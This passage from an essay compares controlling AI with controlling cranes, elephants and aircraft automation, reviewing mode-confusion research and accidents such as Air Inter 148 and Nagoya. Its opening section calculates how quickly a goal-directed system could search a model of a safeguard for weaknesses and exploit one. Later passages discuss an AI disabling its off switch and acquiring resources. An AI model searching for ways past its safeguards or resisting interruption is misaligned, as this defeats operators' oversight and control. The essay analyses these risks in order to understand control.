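Now consider a system that has a goal the safeguard would frustrate, and a model of the 1,000,000 situations. It checks them in random order and never checks the same one twice. The 10 bad situations divide the 999,990 harmless ones into 11 groups, namely those before the first bad one, those between each bad one and the next, and those after the last. On average the groups are equally large, so the system checks 999,990 / 11 ≈ 90,908 harmless situations before the next check finds a bad one. The usual formula gives the same result:

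(1,000,000 + 1) / (10 + 1) ≈ 90,909.

The search is dangerous because the system makes its tries in a model, where its operators see no failed attempts from which they could learn. Avoiding repetition saves only about 9 per cent of the tries that the random fault needs, but a system that can check a thousand situations a second needs only about a minute and a half. Once it has found a bad situation, it can wait for that situation or bring it about. If the model is right, the safeguard is then almost certain to fail, instead of having a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing.

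The calculation also shows why an excellent repair may achieve little against a search. Suppose engineers remove 9 of the 10 weaknesses. The random fault now defeats the safeguard once in 1,000,000 trials, or about once in 270 years, which is almost 250 years longer than before. The search now takes about 500,000 checks on average, or a little over eight minutes, which is seven minutes longer than before.

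The example assumes three things that the search needs. First, the system's model must include the weakness. If all 10 bad situations depend on a wire missing from the model, the system can check all one million situations and find none of them. The system must also be able to reach a bad situation, and it must have a goal that gives it a reason to look for one. Engineers can work on each of these, for instance by hiding details of the safeguard or limiting what the system can do. But a clever system would not check situations at random. If it could rule out 99 per cent of them without losing any of the 10, it would need only about 900 checks.

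Aircraft certification relies on calculating the probability of random faults. In the United States and Europe, regulators require that each catastrophic failure condition, such as the loss of all flight controls, occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this figure from accident records. Large aircraft once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of these came from failures of the aircraft's systems, or about one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided that risk among them, which gives about one per billion hours for each.

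Engineers reach such a low figure mainly by duplicating parts. If each of two hydraulic systems fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers work hard to find anything that could break both systems at once, such as a single burst tyre. But the calculation also assumes that a failed system will not try to disable the other one. This is obviously true of hydraulic pumps, and it is a large part of why passengers can trust an aircraft with thousands of parts that sometimes fail.

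People do search for weaknesses, and the one-in-a-billion target does not protect against them. After the hijackings of September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors designed to withstand a break-in. On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit, and his co-pilot locked the door and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The captain tried to force his way back in but could not. The aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. French investigators found that the co-pilot had briefly selected the same altitude on the previous flight that day, also while the captain was away. The aircraft had no fault, but the co-pilot had a goal, predicted how the captain would respond, and used the reinforced door to stop him.

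Russell also compared AI with aircraft in his spoken Senate statement, which his Berkeley research centre, CHAI, published as *AI Regulation* (2023). He said that safe AI needs analytic predictability as much as an airliner's autopilot does. The demand is sensible, but an autopilot is a much easier case. Engineers can analyse how it responds to a gust because the gust does not depend on their analysis.

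The weaker side can search for weaknesses too, which is some comfort to defenders of the cockpit argument. Russell's testimony describes Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. An average player could beat them with an unusual but legal style of play that would not trouble a human opponent. Millions of practice games had not removed this weakness, and researchers found it by training another program to look for weaknesses. People may therefore find flaws in a system that is much better than they are. In this case, though, the Go programs stayed the same while the researchers searched, and they had no way to hide their weaknesses.

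Bacteria are a harder case for the critics, because they defeat safeguards without goals or planning. Suppose that a mutation makes a bacterium resistant to an antibiotic once in 100 million divisions. After a billion divisions there will be about ten resistant bacteria, and the drug then kills most of their competitors. The population has carried out a search and kept the result, although no bacterium predicted anything. Carlsmith mentions pathogens and computer viruses as closer comparisons than nuclear contamination, though he notes that they too lack the agency and intelligence he has in mind. These cases show that something without goals can still be hard to contain. Cranes are easier to contain because, besides lacking goals, they do not multiply, and a crane that escapes its limiter passes nothing on to other cranes.

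### Whose goals are they?

"No goals of its own" can mean several things, and the reply is much weaker on some readings than on others. An *assigned goal* is one that people deliberately give a system, such as the destination in Russell's navigation app. All the goals of Wiener's war machine are assigned, and so are most of those Samuel had in mind. In one sense these goals are not the machine's own, because they come from its users or designers. But a machine can still cause a bad result by pursuing an assigned goal if people have described the goal badly. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold.

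A *learned goal* is one that a system acquires in training without anyone specifying it. Russell explains how this could happen in a language model, which learns to imitate human writing. People write with aims, such as persuading a reader, selling a product or winning an election. A system that learns to predict their words may do so partly by learning those aims. Something in a conversation could then trigger one of them, and the system would choose its words to achieve it. The aims need not be consistent, so the same model might try to persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax. Russell presents this as a possibility, and experiments have to show whether present systems have such goals and how stable they are.

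Samuel might say that learned goals are still the programmer's, because they follow from the training rules that the programmer specified. The programmer does cause these goals in that sense, but controlling a system requires knowing what its goals are and being able to correct them, and causing them guarantees neither. Similarly, parents cause their child's accent by choosing where to live, but they don't intend the accent and may be unable to change it.

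An *instrumental goal* is a goal that a system pursues because it helps with another goal. For example, a traveller who wants to reach New York takes on the goal of buying a ticket. Carlsmith cites an experiment by the AI company OpenAI in which two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The experimenters rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them. They did not reward either team for handling the blocks or ramps, but both learned strategies that depended on getting control of them.

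The experiment shows that a system can start to acquire resources without being asked. It is weak evidence about whether a system would resist people, since the game had no operator for the agents to resist. The blocks were also the most useful objects in a very simple world. In a more complex world, a system might have many ways to reach its goal without taking anything from anyone.

Samuel's phrase "subsidiary intentions" describes instrumental goals quite well. He thought they were harmless because they came from the programmer's intentions. But on Russell's reasoning about the off switch, preventing an interruption may be one of these subsidiary intentions. A machine with no goals of its own in Samuel's sense could therefore still act against its operator.

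Goals can also make a system easier to control. Carlsmith notes that objectives can include limits on what kinds of power a system may seek. Designers could, for example, build a system that shuts down or asks for guidance when it meets a situation they did not plan for. A planner with that objective might understand how to disable its off switch but have no reason to do so. Intelligence and planning make resistance possible, but the system's goals determine whether it has a reason to resist. The difficulty is giving a system the right goals and then checking that it has them, neither of which is needed to control a crane.

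### Elephants and their handlers

Cranes neither have goals nor plan against their operators, whereas working elephants have goals in the full sense but don't plan against their handlers. A large Asian bull elephant weighs about four tonnes and can easily kill a person. It looks for food, seeks company, avoids pain and tries another way when the first one fails. Yet for thousands of years, handlers have ridden elephants into forests and made them haul timber. In Myanmar, timber elephants traditionally work during the day and feed in the forest at night, and their handlers go out to find them in the morning.

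People control elephants, which have goals of their own, so goals alone do not make control impossible. A handler gives the elephant food and rest, guides it with words and with his feet behind its ears, and carries a hook in case these are not enough. Much of his control comes from harsh training when the elephant was young and small enough for people to restrain. The elephant's goals help him control it as much as they hinder him, because he can offer it something it wants, which a crane operator cannot do with a crane.

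Elephants do kill handlers, however, and they can do it without a plan. Adult males go through periods called musth, when their testosterone rises sharply and they become aggressive. Handlers usually chain them and stop working them until musth passes. Goals and strength are therefore enough to make an elephant more dangerous than a crane, and to let it escape human control for a few minutes or days. But the danger is limited to one animal, people can usually see it coming, and the elephant does not use its freedom to stop people from chaining it again.

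Ancient armies had a crude off switch for elephants. According to the Roman historian Livy, the elephant riders of the Carthaginian general Hasdrubal carried a chisel and a mallet. If an elephant panicked and ran at its own side, the rider hammered the chisel into its neck. Livy writes that at the battle of the Metaurus in 207 BC, the riders killed more of the elephants than the enemy did. The method worked because the elephants did not know what the chisel was for. An elephant that knew would have had a reason to throw off its rider before the battle.

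Elephants may be capable of a little of this kind of planning. J. H. Williams, who worked with timber elephants in Burma between the world wars, wrote in *Elephant Bill* (1950) that handlers hung wooden bells on the animals to locate them. He reported that some young elephants plugged their bells with mud and then crept into banana groves at night. This is an anecdote, and Williams may have misread why the bells were muddy. If he was right, the elephants got what they wanted by keeping information from their handlers rather than by using their strength.

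Even so, the handler had little to fear from such tricks. He could follow the tracks in the morning, clean out the bell and tie the animal up the next night. He planned over months and could learn from other handlers, while the elephant planned only far enough ahead to get the bananas. Elephants are therefore better evidence for the cockpit argument than cranes, because they have goals and people have long controlled them despite being weaker. But the people were always the better planners, so this record supports confidence about AI only as long as people also plan better than AI.

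## How pilots lose track of what the autopilot is doing

Pilots sometimes misunderstand what an autopilot is doing, even though it gains nothing from their mistake, unlike an elephant that muffles its bell and benefits from its handler's ignorance. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, conclude that operators can lose track of a machine that has no will and very little intelligence.

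Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, summed up several years of such research on airline pilots. They found that trouble is most likely when the automation acts without a command just beforehand, the pilots only partly understand how it works, and the displays give weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. This can happen even if the automation has no goals like a pilot's and doesn't predict what the pilots will do.

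Woods and Sarter credit automation with making flying safer and cheaper. They object to the habit of blaming either the pilot or the machine when pilots lose track of what the automation is doing. When they confronted designers with such cases, some replied that the system had "performed as designed" and that the pilots had behaved erratically. Woods and Sarter think this misses the point, because a system can work as its designers intended and still be too hard for its operators to follow. If they are right, premise 2 of the cockpit argument, that the pilot controls the airliner, is in doubt.

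### Modes, armed and engaged

A *mode* is a state of an automated system that determines how it responds to a given input. Caps lock switches a keyboard between two modes, so the same letter key can produce a small letter or a capital. Modern airliners typically have more than 20 modes for automatic flight. In one, the autopilot climbs at a rate the pilot has chosen, and in another it climbs at whatever rate keeps the airspeed constant.

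A mode is *engaged* when it is steering the aircraft and *armed* when it is set to take effect once a condition is met. A pilot who wants to climb to 5,000 feet can engage a climbing mode and arm an altitude capture, which will end the climb at that height. Short labels on the instrument panel show which modes are engaged and which are armed.

An *indirect mode change* is one that the system makes without a direct command. For example, the Boeing 737-300 leaves its vertical speed mode if the pilot has asked for a climb so steep that the airspeed goes outside its target range. Most indirect changes are useful, since pilots don't want to have to press a button at the exact moment the aircraft should begin to level off. But the pilot has to notice them, because the same input may have a different effect after the change.

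*Mode confusion* is an operator's mistaken belief about which mode a system is in or what that mode will do. It often leads to an *automation surprise*, in which the system behaves differently from what the operator expects. But a pilot can be wrong about the mode for an hour without consequence, and a broken sensor can surprise a pilot who understands the modes. Woods and Sarter found that crews usually discover their mistake from the movement of the aircraft, such as a climb past the chosen altitude, and seldom from the mode labels. By then they may have little time to correct it.

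The aviation psychologist Earl Wiener (not the Norbert Wiener who argued with Samuel) reported in 1989 that pilots in automated cockpits most often asked what the system was doing, why it had done that and what it would do next. People ask the same questions about a colleague who has his own plans. Woods and Sarter quote a joke that defines an agent as a program with an interface so obscure that users have to think of it as a quirky but powerful person. The joke is also a serious warning to both sides of the argument about AI, since a machine can seem to have intentions merely because nobody can see its settings.

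### An entry of 33

On the early Airbus A320, a single knob set how steeply the autopilot would descend. A button on the same panel switched the knob's setting between vertical speed, in hundreds of feet per minute, and flight path angle, in tenths of a degree. An entry of 33 could therefore mean 3,300 feet per minute or 3.3 degrees, and the window above the knob displayed these as -33 and -3.3.

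The difference is large. An aircraft with a ground speed of 145 knots covers about 14,700 feet a minute, so on a path of 3.3 degrees it loses

14,700 × tan 3.3° ≈ 850 feet a minute.

In vertical speed mode, the same two digits would make the aircraft descend almost four times as fast, at an angle of nearly 13 degrees.

On 20 January 1992, Air Inter Flight 148, an A320 from Lyon, was approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud. The crew had planned a different approach and had to prepare this one in a hurry. They began the final descent at the right place, but descended at about 3,300 feet a minute instead of the roughly 800 they needed. About a minute later the aircraft hit a wooded ridge near Mont Sainte-Odile, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The airline had not fitted the aircraft with a ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when the ground is dangerously close.

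The French commission of inquiry could not establish for certain why the aircraft descended so fast. It considered it fairly probable that the crew had either confused the two modes, perhaps by forgetting to switch between them, or selected the wrong value. It thought a fault in the control panel very unlikely, but believed the panel's design made these crew errors more likely when pilots were busy. The confusion over 33 is only the best explanation available, though popular accounts often state it as fact.

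If that explanation is correct, the autopilot carried out the command it received, and a pilot could have stopped the descent at any moment with one hand. The crew had formal authority, and the altimeter and vertical speed indicator showed the true descent, but the pilots were busy lining up with the runway and did not take in the readings. Airbus later changed the window to display vertical speed in four digits, which makes -3300 much harder to mistake for -3.3.

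### A climb that would not stop

The Air Inter crew probably chose the wrong mode themselves, or left the aircraft in it. In a case that the NASA researcher Everett Palmer published in 1995, the captain had set everything correctly, but an indirect mode change then changed the effect of his next adjustment. The case was one of five deviations from the assigned altitude that researchers observed in a NASA simulator study, in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in the DC-9 and the MD-88.

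The crew had levelled off at 2,100 feet after breaking off a landing, and air traffic control cleared them to climb to 5,000. The autopilot's *pitch mode* determines how the aircraft climbs or descends, and its *altitude capture* setting determines whether the climb stops at a chosen altitude. Close to that altitude, the autopilot automatically switches to a pitch mode that gradually levels the aircraft off. This mode is listed in the table as the levelling mode, but it was labelled ALT CAP in the cockpit, which was easy to confuse with the altitude capture setting.

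| Event | Pitch mode | Altitude capture | Will the aircraft level off at 5,000 feet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The captain enters 5,000 feet and a climb of about 2,000 feet a minute | Vertical speed | Armed | Yes |
| At 4,000 feet he presses the airspeed button | Airspeed | Armed | Yes |
| Three seconds later the autopilot begins to level off | Levelling | No longer armed | Yes |
| A tenth of a second later he sets a climb of about 4,000 feet a minute | Vertical speed | Not armed | No |
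| The aircraft passes 5,000 feet | Vertical speed | Not armed | No |

Before the third row, the captain could turn the wheel to change the rate of climb as often as he liked, and the aircraft would still stop at 5,000 feet. Once the levelling mode had engaged, the capture was no longer armed, so if he turned the wheel, the levelling was cancelled and the aircraft would climb past 5,000 feet. The only sign of this vulnerable state was that a small window had changed from ALT to blank.

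The captain could not have avoided the mistake by paying attention at that moment, because a tenth of a second is too short for anyone to see a label change and stop a hand that is already moving. He had roughly 15 seconds to notice it afterwards, while the aircraft climbed the remaining thousand feet, but he noticed only when it passed 5,000 feet, and said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed the altitude hold button, switched off the autothrottle, which controls engine power, and levelled off at about 5,500 feet. Air traffic controllers often keep aircraft only 1,000 feet apart vertically, so on a real flight he would have used up half of that separation.

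His remark was also wrong. The capture had armed, but his own adjustment then cancelled the resulting levelling-off. A pilot who draws his conclusion will check more carefully next time that the capture has armed, and will find that it has, but this check will not prevent him from making the same adjustment at the same moment.

A defender of the cockpit argument can point out that the captain regained control within seconds of noticing a problem. He did not need to understand the autopilot to do so, because the altitude hold button still worked.

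### Searching for surprises by computer

Leveson and Palmer (1997), in *Designing automation to reduce operator errors*, proposed looking for such traps before pilots encounter them. They wrote a formal description of the relevant part of the autopilot's behaviour and searched it by hand for features that tend to mislead operators, including indirect mode changes. They found the automatic change in the third row of the table and the confusing interaction between the levelling mode and the capture.

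The computer scientist John Rushby used a computer to do the search. *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) starts from the idea that both the autopilot and the pilot's understanding of it can be described as a *state machine*, which is a list of the states something can be in and the events that move it from one to another. The pilot's version has only three states, which are capture inactive, capture active and holding altitude. Once active, the capture stays active until the aircraft reaches the target altitude, unless the pilot cancels it. This version leaves out the levelling mode, but the omission does no harm by itself, just as a driver can manage without knowing what the gearbox does.

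*Model checking* means having a program work through every state that a system can reach and test whether a given condition always holds. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, ran the autopilot and the pilot's version of it side by side. His condition was that, in every reachable state,

the pilot believes a capture is active if and only if (the capture is armed or the levelling mode is engaged).

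The program found a violation in 0.24 seconds on a computer from around 2000. The violation reproduces the captain's mistake in three steps: the pilot arms the capture, the aircraft gets near the altitude, and the pilot selects vertical speed. The left side of the condition is then true, and both halves of the right side are false.

Rushby needed three changes to fix the problem. He first kept the capture armed until the aircraft reached the altitude and started to hold it, as Leveson and Palmer had suggested. The program then found a new surprise. If the pilot pressed altitude hold during the climb, the autopilot would now disarm the capture, but the pilot would think it was still armed. Rushby changed the design so that altitude hold only suspended the capture, and the program found another surprise. Pressing the capture button a second time normally cancels the capture, but if the levelling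 mode had already engaged, the aircraft would level off anyway. Rushby then made the autopilot ignore the button during levelling, and the program reported no errors.

The repaired system had only seven reachable states. The capture could be armed or not in each of three ordinary pitch modes, which makes six, and the levelling mode was the seventh. Leveson and Palmer had examined the design carefully by hand and warned that their repair might conflict with the designers' other goals, but they had not reported the first of the new surprises. If experts can overlook a problem in a system this small, a tired pilot can hardly be blamed for missing one in a cockpit with dozens of interacting settings.

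Rushby also modeled a forgetful pilot, whose belief about whether the capture was armed could flip at random. He gave her a light that was on exactly when the capture was armed, and had her check it before every action. The program then found no case in which one of her actions surprised her. This result is a fairly strong argument for good displays, but it assumes that the pilot always looks at the light and understands it.

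The method has other limits, most of which Rushby states himself. He did not know whether his description matched the real MD-88. The pilot's version is a guess at what a reasonable pilot might believe, and the method leaves out fatigue, distraction and the difficulty of recalling the right rule. It can show that a sequence of events could confuse a pilot, but not how often that happens.

It is still good news for people who want to control automation, because here the engineers do the searching, and the autopilot's rules don't change while the program checks every case. Model checkers routinely handle tens of millions of states, but they need a written description of those states. An autopilot has one because people wrote its rules.

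### What pilots know and where they look

Rushby's pilot was imaginary, so evidence about real pilots has to come from elsewhere. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, combined a survey, observations of training and a simulator experiment, all on the 737-300. They sent the survey to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies, and first published the results in 1992. They asked the pilots for specific occasions when the flight management system, the computer that can fly a programmed route, had surprised them.

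The replies included 28 reports about mode changes that nobody had commanded. In most of these, the system had automatically left vertical speed mode, which can dramatically change the rate of climb or descent. Another 38 reports concerned how the system calculates and follows a vertical path. In one case, the crew had programmed a cruising altitude of 31,000 feet but levelled off at 29,000 on instructions from air traffic control and did not correct the entry. When they reached the calculated point for starting the descent, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots. By the time they had worked out why and started down, getting back to the computer's path required a descent of 6,000 feet a minute, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

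The survey is more useful for identifying problems than for measuring how common they are. Only 15 per cent of the pilots replied, pilots who had problems to report were probably more likely to reply, and the questions were about surprises. Sarter and Woods therefore also watched ten crews of experienced pilots learn to fly the 737-300. The crews learned the standard procedures quickly. But even in the last sessions, many had trouble keeping track of uncommanded mode changes and could not apply what they knew to an unfamiliar situation.

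In the experiment, 20 airline pilots flew a simulated one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience with the aircraft and six were finishing their training. An instructor acted as the second pilot, and an observer recorded what each pilot did and asked questions during quiet periods. Fewer than six of the 20 had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but more than 14 made mistakes on seven other tasks.

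One of these tasks was to abandon a take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle will push the throttle levers forward again if the pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it. Sixteen pilots described the procedure without mentioning this. Only four disconnected the autothrottle straight away, and one of them could not explain why this mattered. Another task was to leave the approach mode after it had locked on to the radio beams that guide an aircraft to the runway. Three pilots knew all three ways of doing it, and seven knew none.

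These results show gaps in knowledge more clearly than failures of control. The pilots who made mistakes on the abandoned take-off were describing what they would do, and two of them suggested that they would hold the levers back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubted this, because a pilot who does not expect the levers to move has no reason to hold them. Their doubt is reasonable, but only a test with moving levers would show whether pilots would hold them back.

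The experimenters also cut off the signal for the glide slope, the beam that marks the correct path of descent, and its indications vanished from the main instrument. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the instrument.

*What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), a talk given in London, describes the design of a later experiment on where pilots look. Mumaw developed it at Boeing with NASA, Sarter and the psychologist Christopher Wickens. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator for an hour, from San Francisco to Los Angeles, while equipment recorded their eye movements. At three points, the experimenters artificially changed a mode label to see whether the pilots would notice. Other events forced the pilots to leave an automatic mode and work out how to return to it.

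A study published in 2007 found that pilots watched basic quantities such as speed and altitude much more than the labels showing the autopilot's mode. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected had engaged, or missed automatic mode changes. At other times, they looked at the label but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* concludes more generally that looking at an indication does not guarantee understanding it. It adds that an operator may also be aware of something without having looked at it, so eye movements alone cannot measure how much a pilot knows.

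Pilots have some reason to watch altitude and speed more than the mode label, since altitude and speed determine whether the aircraft is safe now, and a mode error will eventually affect one of them. But pilots who rely on them will notice the error later than they would from the label. The MD-88 captain, for example, could not have detected the error from the altitude until the altitude was already wrong.

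### Whether better displays and training are the cure

A manufacturer could accept all of this and still argue that the problem is temporary. On this view, pilots were confused because the first automated cockpits had poor displays and airlines trained them for an older kind of aircraft. The confusion will disappear once pilots have clear labels and understand the system properly.

The best support for this comes from Sarter and Woods's own experiment. Five of the six pilots in training entered a new target and then forgot, at least once, to engage a mode that would fly to it. Only two of the 14 experienced pilots did so, once each. When asked what happens if a pilot demands too steep a climb in vertical speed mode, nine of the 14 experienced pilots answered correctly, and none of the six in training did. The groups are small, but the differences are large, and it would be surprising if practice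 did not help. The change to the A320's window also supports the manufacturer's case, since it removed a specific ambiguity with little inconvenience to the pilots.

Experience did not remove the problem, however. All 20 pilots in the eye-tracking study flew the 747-400 exclusively, and they still missed mode changes. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which aircraft automation had behaved unexpectedly. Depending on the event, between 19 and 86 per cent gave a complete and correct explanation. Pilots evidently understand some parts of the automation well and others badly, so an average score would be a poor guide to whether they understand the part that matters on a given flight.

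Pilots also lost track of the automation in newer aircraft. In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Sarter and Woods (2000) studied pilots in simulated full flights on the Airbus A320, then among the most advanced airliners. Mode errors and surprises still occurred, and there seemed to be more occasions when pilots might respond too late, or not at all, to something undesirable the system did. Sarter and Woods suggest that this may be because the A320's systems are more autonomous and more closely connected. If so, better automation can reduce pilots' workload while making it harder for them to notice when something is wrong. The findings are based on the displays the A320 had at the time.

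These experiments show what pilots can miss in an hour full of deliberate traps, but not how often they miss it on an ordinary flight, where a second pilot is also watching. Many airlines have one pilot call out each mode change to the other. The Flight Safety Foundation advises pilots to monitor the controls and displays so that they always know what they have told the aircraft to do, whether it is doing it, and what they have planned for it to do next. This is good advice, but a pilot can be confident and still wrong about what the aircraft will do next, as the MD-88 captain was.

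It is also unclear how to train pilots to look in the right place. Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues found in *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study* that successful pilots shifted their gaze to whichever display mattered most for the problem. They therefore question how far anyone can identify and teach a fixed pattern of looking. A pilot who knows what kind of problem she has will look at the right instrument, but a pilot in mode confusion does not know that she has a problem.

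Cost and time also limit the remedies. Mumaw said in 2000 that new displays would take longer to introduce than better training. He also said that pilots' courses taught them how to operate the automation but too little about why it behaves as it does and when to use each mode. Airlines expected pilots to learn the rest on the job, where they often had no teacher and could not easily see how the system worked. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that manufacturers were building systems that took longer to learn than the airlines had time to teach. When training methods improved, airlines tended to shorten the course. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, reviewed the subject in the mid-1990s after several accidents. According to the journalist David Learmount, it concluded that automated aircraft often surprise their pilots, but it could not find a single solution.

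Airlines have also tried a cruder remedy: using less of the automation. Some training managers said they had dealt with a troublesome feature by adopting a policy on it or by not using it at all. One said pilots most need to learn when to "click it off". That is sensible for a pilot who has noticed that the aircraft is not doing what she wants. The crew of Flight 148 could have turned off the autopilot at any point in the descent, but as far as anyone can tell, they thought it was flying the approach they had planned.

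## Accidents in which automation acted against the crew's intention

The crew of Air Inter 148 apparently noticed nothing wrong, but other crews have noticed a problem and pushed or pulled on the controls while an automatic system moved the aircraft the opposite way. Investigators can usually establish what a crew believed, what the automation was doing and what signs of trouble it gave. They can often also work out how long the mismatch lasted and whether the crew could have disconnected the system. These findings vary widely, even between accidents that are superficially similar.

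### Pushing against the autopilot

A pilot can lower an airliner's nose by pushing the control column, which tilts the elevators at the back of the *horizontal stabiliser*, the small wing at the tail. The whole stabiliser can also tilt to lower the nose, but it moves more slowly. Pilots use it to *trim* the aircraft, so that it holds its attitude without constant pressure on the column, and an autopilot trims automatically. On the Airbus A300-600, the stabiliser and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, so moving the stabiliser by one degree has considerably more effect than moving the elevators by one degree. If a pilot holds the elevators one way while the autopilot keeps moving the stabiliser the other way, the stabiliser's effect eventually exceeds that of the elevators.

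On 11 February 1991, air traffic control told the crew of an Airbus A310 to break off their landing near Moscow. The aircraft belonged to Interflug, formerly the East German state airline, and had 109 people on board. The crew engaged *go-around mode*, in which the automation adds power and climbs away from the runway. The aircraft was light and climbed steeply, so the pilot pushed the column forward to lower the nose. The autopilot, which was still engaged, compensated for his push by trimming the nose up. The elevators ended at 14 degrees nose-down and the stabiliser at 12 degrees nose-up. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), which Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission published after a later crash, summarises the German inquiry into the incident.

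The autopilot then switched automatically to the mode that levels the aircraft off at a chosen altitude. On this aircraft, a firm push on the column disconnected the autopilot in most modes, but not in go-around mode. The pilot's push, which had earlier made the autopilot trim against it, now disconnected the autopilot, and the stabiliser stayed where the autopilot had set it. The nose rose to 88 degrees, almost vertical, and the speed fell to 30 knots. The aircraft stalled, its wings meeting the air at too steep an angle to hold it up, and dropped to 1,487 feet before climbing again.

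The aircraft repeated this cycle of climb, stall and dive, going higher each time, and reached 11,755 feet on the fourth climb. The crew believed throughout that the autopilot was still engaged, but it was already off for most of that time, so disconnecting it could not have helped them. They also did not realise how far out of trim the aircraft was. They recovered after roughly six minutes, when they reduced the engine power and operated the electric trim without meaning to. Everyone on board survived.

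Three years later, on 26 April 1994, a China Airlines crew had the same problem much closer to the ground. The first officer of Flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R from Taipei, was flying the approach to Nagoya by hand after dark. At about 1,070 feet, he accidentally triggered go-around mode. The go-around lever sat just below the thrust lever knobs and moved in the same direction a pilot pulls to reduce power, so it was easy to move by mistake. The captain noticed within about five seconds and told him to disengage the mode.

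Thirteen seconds after the slip, one of the pilots engaged both autopilots. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission could not determine which pilot did it or whether the other one knew. The pilot was probably trying to get back down to the normal landing path, but the autopilots were in go-around mode and began to raise the nose. The captain repeatedly told the first officer to push. He did, and over about 18 seconds the stabiliser moved from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit.

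The captain knew which mode the aircraft was in, because he mentioned it three times in 35 seconds, but neither pilot seems to have known how to get out of it. One of them probably selected landing mode directly, which had no effect because pilots first had to select one other mode for climbing or descending and another for direction. The aircraft's manual made things worse by describing overriding the autopilot by force as a protection against a faulty autopilot, while also warning that doing so in go-around mode could be hazardous. The investigators thought the captain's experience flying Boeing 747s might have led him to believe that a hard enough push would overrule the autopilot. He might also not have realised that the autopilots were on.

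The crew had signs of what was happening. The instrument panel displayed GO AROUND, the column was unusually heavy, and two trim wheels beside the pilots' seats turned as the stabiliser moved. But the cockpit was dark, the wheels were not always in view, and the first officer did not tell the captain how hard he had to push. The original design included a sound, the "whooler", that played whenever the stabiliser moved. British regulators asked Airbus to reduce excessive use of it during automatic landings, but Airbus removed it from all automatic flight.

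The first officer disconnected the autopilots 31 seconds after they had come on. Two seconds later he told the captain, "Sir, I still cannot push it down." The disconnect button had worked, but it did not return the stabiliser to its earlier position. One of the pilots would have had to hold down the trim switch to do that. The captain, who soon took over, used the switch only in short bursts, apparently unaware of the stabiliser's position.

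When the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air, passed 11.5 degrees, a safety function automatically added engine power to prevent a stall. With the stabiliser so far out of trim, the extra power forced the nose up further. The captain gave up the landing and applied full power himself, and the nose rose to almost 53 degrees. The stall warning stopped after two seconds, probably because the speed had fallen so low that the computer no longer treated the angle-of-attack reading as valid, but the aircraft was still stalled. It hit the ground 100 seconds after the first officer had caught the lever, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

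Airbus had three warnings before Nagoya, the last of which was the Interflug flight. The first came in March 1985, when the crew of an A300-600 pushed against an autopilot that they apparently believed was off. In January 1989, a captain approaching Helsinki in an A300 accidentally engaged go-around mode, as the first officer did at Nagoya, and kept pushing on the controls because he wanted to spare his passengers an unpleasant climb. The nose rose to 35.5 degrees and the speed fell to 94 knots. He then started to trim the nose down by hand and told his first officer to continue, and the aircraft recovered.

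In June 1993, Airbus offered airlines a modification that made the autopilot disconnect in go-around mode if a pilot applied more than 15 kilograms of force to the column above 400 feet. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded that this would have prevented the dangerous trim at Nagoya. Airbus had classed the modification as recommended, not mandatory, and China Airlines decided to install it when a flight control computer needed repair. None needed repair in the ten months before the crash. Even with the modification, a pilot who pushed the column against the autopilot in go-around mode below 400 feet could still put the aircraft out of trim.

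In a similar incident five months later, on 24 September 1994, an A310 from Bucharest was approaching Paris Orly with the autopilot off and the autothrottle on. It flew two knots too fast for its flap setting, which triggered an indirect mode change that the crew did not recognise. The power levers began to move forward, and a pilot then ran the trim nose-up for about ten seconds while pushing the column forward. The aircraft pitched up to 59 degrees and stalled, and the crew recovered at 830 feet. French investigators attributed the trim in this case to the pilot's use of the switch, not to the autopilot.

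### The cruise ship Royal Majesty

The mismatch lasted about 34 hours on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, compared with less than two minutes at Nagoya, and nobody on the bridge struggled with anything. The ship left Bermuda for Boston at about midday on 9 June 1995 (Ladkin, Sanders and Stuphorn, 2003). The following night it ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about 7 million dollars.

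Fifty-two minutes after departure, the GPS receiver's antenna cable came apart and the receiver lost its satellite signals. It switched to *dead reckoning*, estimating the ship's position from the last known one, using the ship's speed and heading since then. This method misses sideways drift, so it would not show wind and current carrying a ship bound for Boston towards Nantucket. The NTSB found that the autopilot's makers had not programmed it to detect the change, so it kept steering by the estimate as if it were a satellite position.

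The wind and sea came from the east-northeast and pushed the ship to the west-southwest. Spread over the whole period, the drift was slow:

17 nautical miles / 34 hours = 0.5 nautical miles an hour.

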